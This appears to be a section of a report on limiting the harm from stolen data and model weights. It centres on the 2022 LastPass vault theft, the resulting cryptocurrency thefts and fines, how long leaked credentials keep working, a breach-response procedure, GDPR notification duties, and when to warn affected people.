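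Harjas (2026) goes further in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that the US shouldn't let its laboratories advance the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. Harjas worries that China could steal an automated AI researcher and erase the lead that American developers might otherwise use to work on safety. The argument is strongest for a model that speeds up research, because someone who had it for even a few months could use it to build a better one. It is weaker for models in general, since open-weight ones are already only about three months behind the frontier. A halt would also delay useful work and might let less careful developers catch up.

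A narrower rule would be to set the security level by what a well-funded thief could turn the weights into before open-weight models catch up. If the developer forecasts large gains from further training and they turn out to be small, it has paid for security it didn't need and slowed its researchers for a year. It can then relax the protection, provided the weights contain no private data and reveal little about newer models. But if it had chosen SL2 and the forecast proved right, it could not get stolen weights back.

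## Limiting the harm from copies already taken

Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the organization it was stolen from can only make the copy less useful. How much less useful depends on the asset.

| Stolen asset | How to make the copy worth less | What a thief can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Change them | Open other accounts where the owner reused them |
| Online accounts | Close them | Read anything already downloaded |
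| Source code | Repair the flaws and distribute the fixes | Attack systems that don't have the fixes |
| Encrypted archives | Change any passwords or keys stored inside | Read everything else if the encryption fails |
| Genomes, faces, voices and past conversations | Change what other people let them be used for | Identify, impersonate or blackmail people for life |

The harm from data in the last row can still be reduced. A customer can't change their voice, but their bank can stop accepting it as proof of identity. A 2008 US law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, which makes a stolen genome less useful to them. The law doesn't cover life insurance, though, and it won't deter a blackmailer.

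### The LastPass thefts

LastPass is a password manager that stores each user's passwords and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. The user opens the vault with a master password, which LastPass never receives. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes how an intruder copied the vaults in 2022 without help from AI.

In August that year, an intruder took 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 code repositories, which included an encrypted key to the customer backups. LastPass thought this key was safe because only four senior engineers could decrypt it. Between 16 and 18 August, it replaced the access keys that were also needed to reach the backups. But by then an intruder had captured one of the four engineers' master passwords through the engineer's home computer. The intruder found both the decryption key and a working access key in the engineer's vault, and copied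 the backups between 19 August and 22 September.

The backups held the encrypted vaults of 1,216,107 people in the UK. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, by the cryptocurrency-tracking company TRM Labs, puts the worldwide number at about 30 million. LastPass had not separately encrypted the website addresses saved in each vault, so the thief could see who used cryptocurrency exchanges, and probably attacked those vaults first.

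LastPass told its customers on 22 December that somebody had copied the vaults. The copying had begun 125 days earlier. The company said guessing a master password that followed its default settings would take millions of years, and that customers with such passwords had "no recommended actions" to take. It suggested that customers with weaker master passwords consider changing the passwords stored in their vaults.

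Nobody needed to break the vaults' AES-256 encryption, because someone with a copy can guess master passwords without any limit on attempts. LastPass slowed this down by putting each password through many rounds of a calculation to produce the key. The time needed to try every likely password is

time = N × r / h

Here N is the number of passwords to try, r is the number of rounds per guess, and h is the number of rounds the thief's hardware can compute per second. The table uses 10 billion for h, roughly the speed of one high-end graphics card. LastPass's default was once 5,000 rounds, was 100,100 in 2022, and is now 600,000.

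| Master password | 5,000 rounds | 100,100 rounds | 600,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a billion likely choices | 8 minutes | 3 hours | 17 hours |
| One of a trillion likely choices | 6 days | 4 months | 23 months |
| 12 random letters and digits | 51 million years | 1 billion years | 6 billion years |

With 100 cards, the four months would shrink to about 28 hours. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that many of the people later robbed were among LastPass's oldest customers and had fairly simple master passwords and far fewer rounds. LastPass had raised its requirements for new users but apparently never moved many old accounts to the new settings.

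### The money and the evidence

By September 2023, researchers were attributing several six-figure cryptocurrency thefts a month to the stolen vaults. In the largest known theft, on 30 January 2024, thieves took $150 million from one person, whom the independent investigator ZachXBT identified as Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. US investigators traced about $23.6 million of the money to exchanges, according to Security Affairs' *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches*.

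The thefts continued. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites ZachXBT's finding that hackers took $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024. TRM Labs traced more than $28 million that thieves stole and laundered in late 2024 and early 2025, and about $7 million more from a wave of thefts it identified in September 2025. These figures may overlap.

The evidence connecting the thefts to LastPass is strong but circumstantial. The researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan worked with dozens of victims and found none of the hijacked email or phone accounts that usually precede such thefts. Every victim had at some point used LastPass to store a seed phrase, a list of words that gives anyone who has it control of a cryptocurrency wallet. In March 2025, a US Secret Service agent wrote in a court filing that investigators had probable cause to believe the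 people who stole data from the password manager had also carried out the $150 million theft. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and LastPass says it has seen no conclusive evidence of a link.

The stolen vaults probably explain most of these thefts, though any single theft could have another cause. The ICO wrote in November 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone reading the vaults' encrypted contents, but it was investigating LastPass's security, whereas the US agents were tracing stolen money and so were better placed to find a link.

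The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, about 75p for each UK customer affected, for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and letting staff use one master password for both work and personal vaults. It rated these failures as low in seriousness and left the copied vaults out of that assessment because the thief couldn't use them in encrypted form. That was reasonable for customers with long random master passwords, but not for those whose passwords a thief could guess within hours.

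LastPass agreed in December 2025 to settle a US lawsuit for at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million to reimburse lost cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025). LastPass denies wrongdoing. The full reimbursement fund would cover about a ninth of the January 2024 theft.

### Which users could have protected themselves

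Most users could have made their stolen vault nearly worthless. They could have changed any website passwords stored in it, starting with email and bank accounts, and moved any coins controlled by a stored seed phrase to a new wallet. The victim of the $150 million theft had 13 months after the December announcement to move the coins.

After the LastPass breach, customers needed to change the passwords they had stored in LastPass. Changing only the master password or deleting the account did not protect them, because the stolen copy still opened with the old master password. About 37,500 UK customers deleted their accounts in the year after LastPass announced the intrusion, and the ICO thinks the breach probably prompted many of these deletions.

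Some users had stored only information they could not change, such as private notes about an illness or an affair. Those notes remain in the stolen vaults, protected only by the strength of the old master passwords.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

Companies often fail to change leaked credentials too. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, looks for passwords and access keys that programmers have left in public code. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of a set GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. At that rate of decline, half of the credentials that worked in January 2026 would still work nearly eight years later.

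The sample includes only credentials that worked when GitGuardian first checked, so it leaves out any that their owners cancelled immediately. The share of all leaked credentials that still work is therefore probably lower. A working credential may also give access to nothing important. But GitGuardian warns that tools can't automatically check many critical credentials, so an unconfirmed one may still work.

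*The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, the company's summary page, plausibly attributes the delay to teams' fear of causing an outage. If nobody knows which programs use a key, cancelling it could stop a payment system. The remedy is to give each program its own key, record who owns it, and practise replacing it before a leak.

### The response procedure

1. **Record exactly what the thief took.** List the data, its date, the people it describes, the encryption method and where every key was. For LastPass, a useful list would have included each account's number of rounds, because it shows which customers a thief could attack most cheaply. Describe the stolen data without keeping an extra copy of it. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, notes that 23andMe kept inadequate records of its breach and gave the ICO so little detail that the regulator had to ask repeated follow-up questions.

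2. **Change what can be changed.** Start with whatever a thief can use today. Treat an encrypted key as stolen even if its decryption key seems safe, since LastPass's mistake was to rely on that separation. Make sure the intruder can't read the place where the new keys will be stored, and test that the old ones no longer work. Re-encrypting the holder's own archive protects it only against later thefts.

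3. **Name the capability that would make the rest dangerous.** "Better AI" is too vague to watch for. "A practical attack on 2,048-bit RSA" or "an agent that identifies 5% of our test records at 90% precision" tells people what to look for.

4. **Assign someone to watch for it.** Give the job to a post, with a deputy, so that it doesn't lapse when an employee leaves. State which tests and announcements the watcher follows, and when the content will stop mattering, so that the job has an end. If the company is sold, the duty should pass to the buyer along with the records.

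5. **Decide in advance whom to warn.** Rank people by how badly the leak could hurt them and how much they could do about it. Draft the message now, and keep a small, separately protected list of contact details. Many email addresses will have stopped working after ten years, so the list needs another way to reach those at greatest risk.

Suppose a clinic loses a backup containing 40,000 patient files and some staff passwords. The files are encrypted with AES-256, but the backup includes their key, encrypted with RSA. The clinic changes the passwords that day. It can't do anything about the stolen files, so it identifies an attack on RSA as the danger and tells its security officer to follow warnings from the national cyber agency. It also lists the patients to warn, starting with those whose files mention a violent partner or give a new address. Some of them may want to know at once, because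 they might not have time to move after the files are decrypted.

### When an old leak creates new duties

Under the GDPR, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach must tell its regulator without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Lewis Silkin notes that 23andMe missed this deadline after treating several warning signs as isolated incidents. If the risk is likely to be high, the organisation must also tell the people affected, unless encryption makes the data unintelligible to the thief. It must record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

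That exemption can expire, because the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification state that the organisation has to reassess the risk if, for instance, somebody later obtains the key or finds a weakness in the encryption software. A company that lost an archive protected by a 256-bit elliptic curve in 2023 should therefore reassess the risk in light of the 2026 warnings about such curves. The GDPR doesn't specify whether a new 72-hour period starts when the risk changes, so it is safer to assume that it does.

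These rules are harder to apply to an advance in re-identification. If a thief took data that was truly anonymous at the time, there was no personal data breach to report. If the data later becomes personal again under the EDPB's draft test, the holder has the usual duties for its own copy, but it's unclear whether the old theft becomes a reportable breach. Reporting it is safer, particularly if the people affected can still protect themselves.

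If the holder published the data deliberately, there was no breach of security, so a new attack doesn't trigger the breach rules. But a holder that leaves the file online is now publishing personal data and needs a legal basis. If someone in the file asks to have their data erased and has a right to this, the holder must erase it and take reasonable steps to pass the request on to others who are using the data.

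In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours. This would reduce paperwork, but regulators would hear about fewer thefts of encrypted archives, which are the thefts most likely to become dangerous later.

### Whether to warn people about a harm that may never come

A warning is worth sending if

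chance of harm × chance that the warning prevents it × harm > cost of the warning

A warning takes up the recipient's time and causes worry. Suppose a LastPass customer had $50,000 in a wallet, a 1% chance of losing it, and a 20% chance of moving it after a clear warning. The warning would save $100 on average, for perhaps an hour's work. Bloomberg Law's *LastPass User Blames Password Vault for $200,000 Crypto Loss* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which a customer who had stored a seed phrase says he lost $200,000 and never received notice of the breach. If he is right, one specific email might have prevented the loss.

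The case for warning people is much weaker when the stolen data is a genome, because the recipient can't change it. People who receive many alarming letters may stop reading them, and criminals can send convincing imitations. A public warning can also point other attackers to a file they had overlooked. Warnings don't always work, either. Bax says some people moved their money after the 2023 reports, but the thefts continued.

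Still, the holder is a poor judge of how much a warning would help. It can't know who is hiding from a former partner, or who would refuse to give DNA to a second company after learning about the first leak. It also has a reason to stay quiet, since a warning may lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. Monahan accuses LastPass of denying the danger when it could have urged people to change their credentials.

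The case for warning people is therefore strongest when they can still change something, and the message should tell them what to change. Everyone else should get one plain notice soon after the theft, explaining what they can't change and what event would lead the holder to write again. That way, people get only one worrying letter if the event never happens, and the holder already knows whom to contact and what to tell them if it does.
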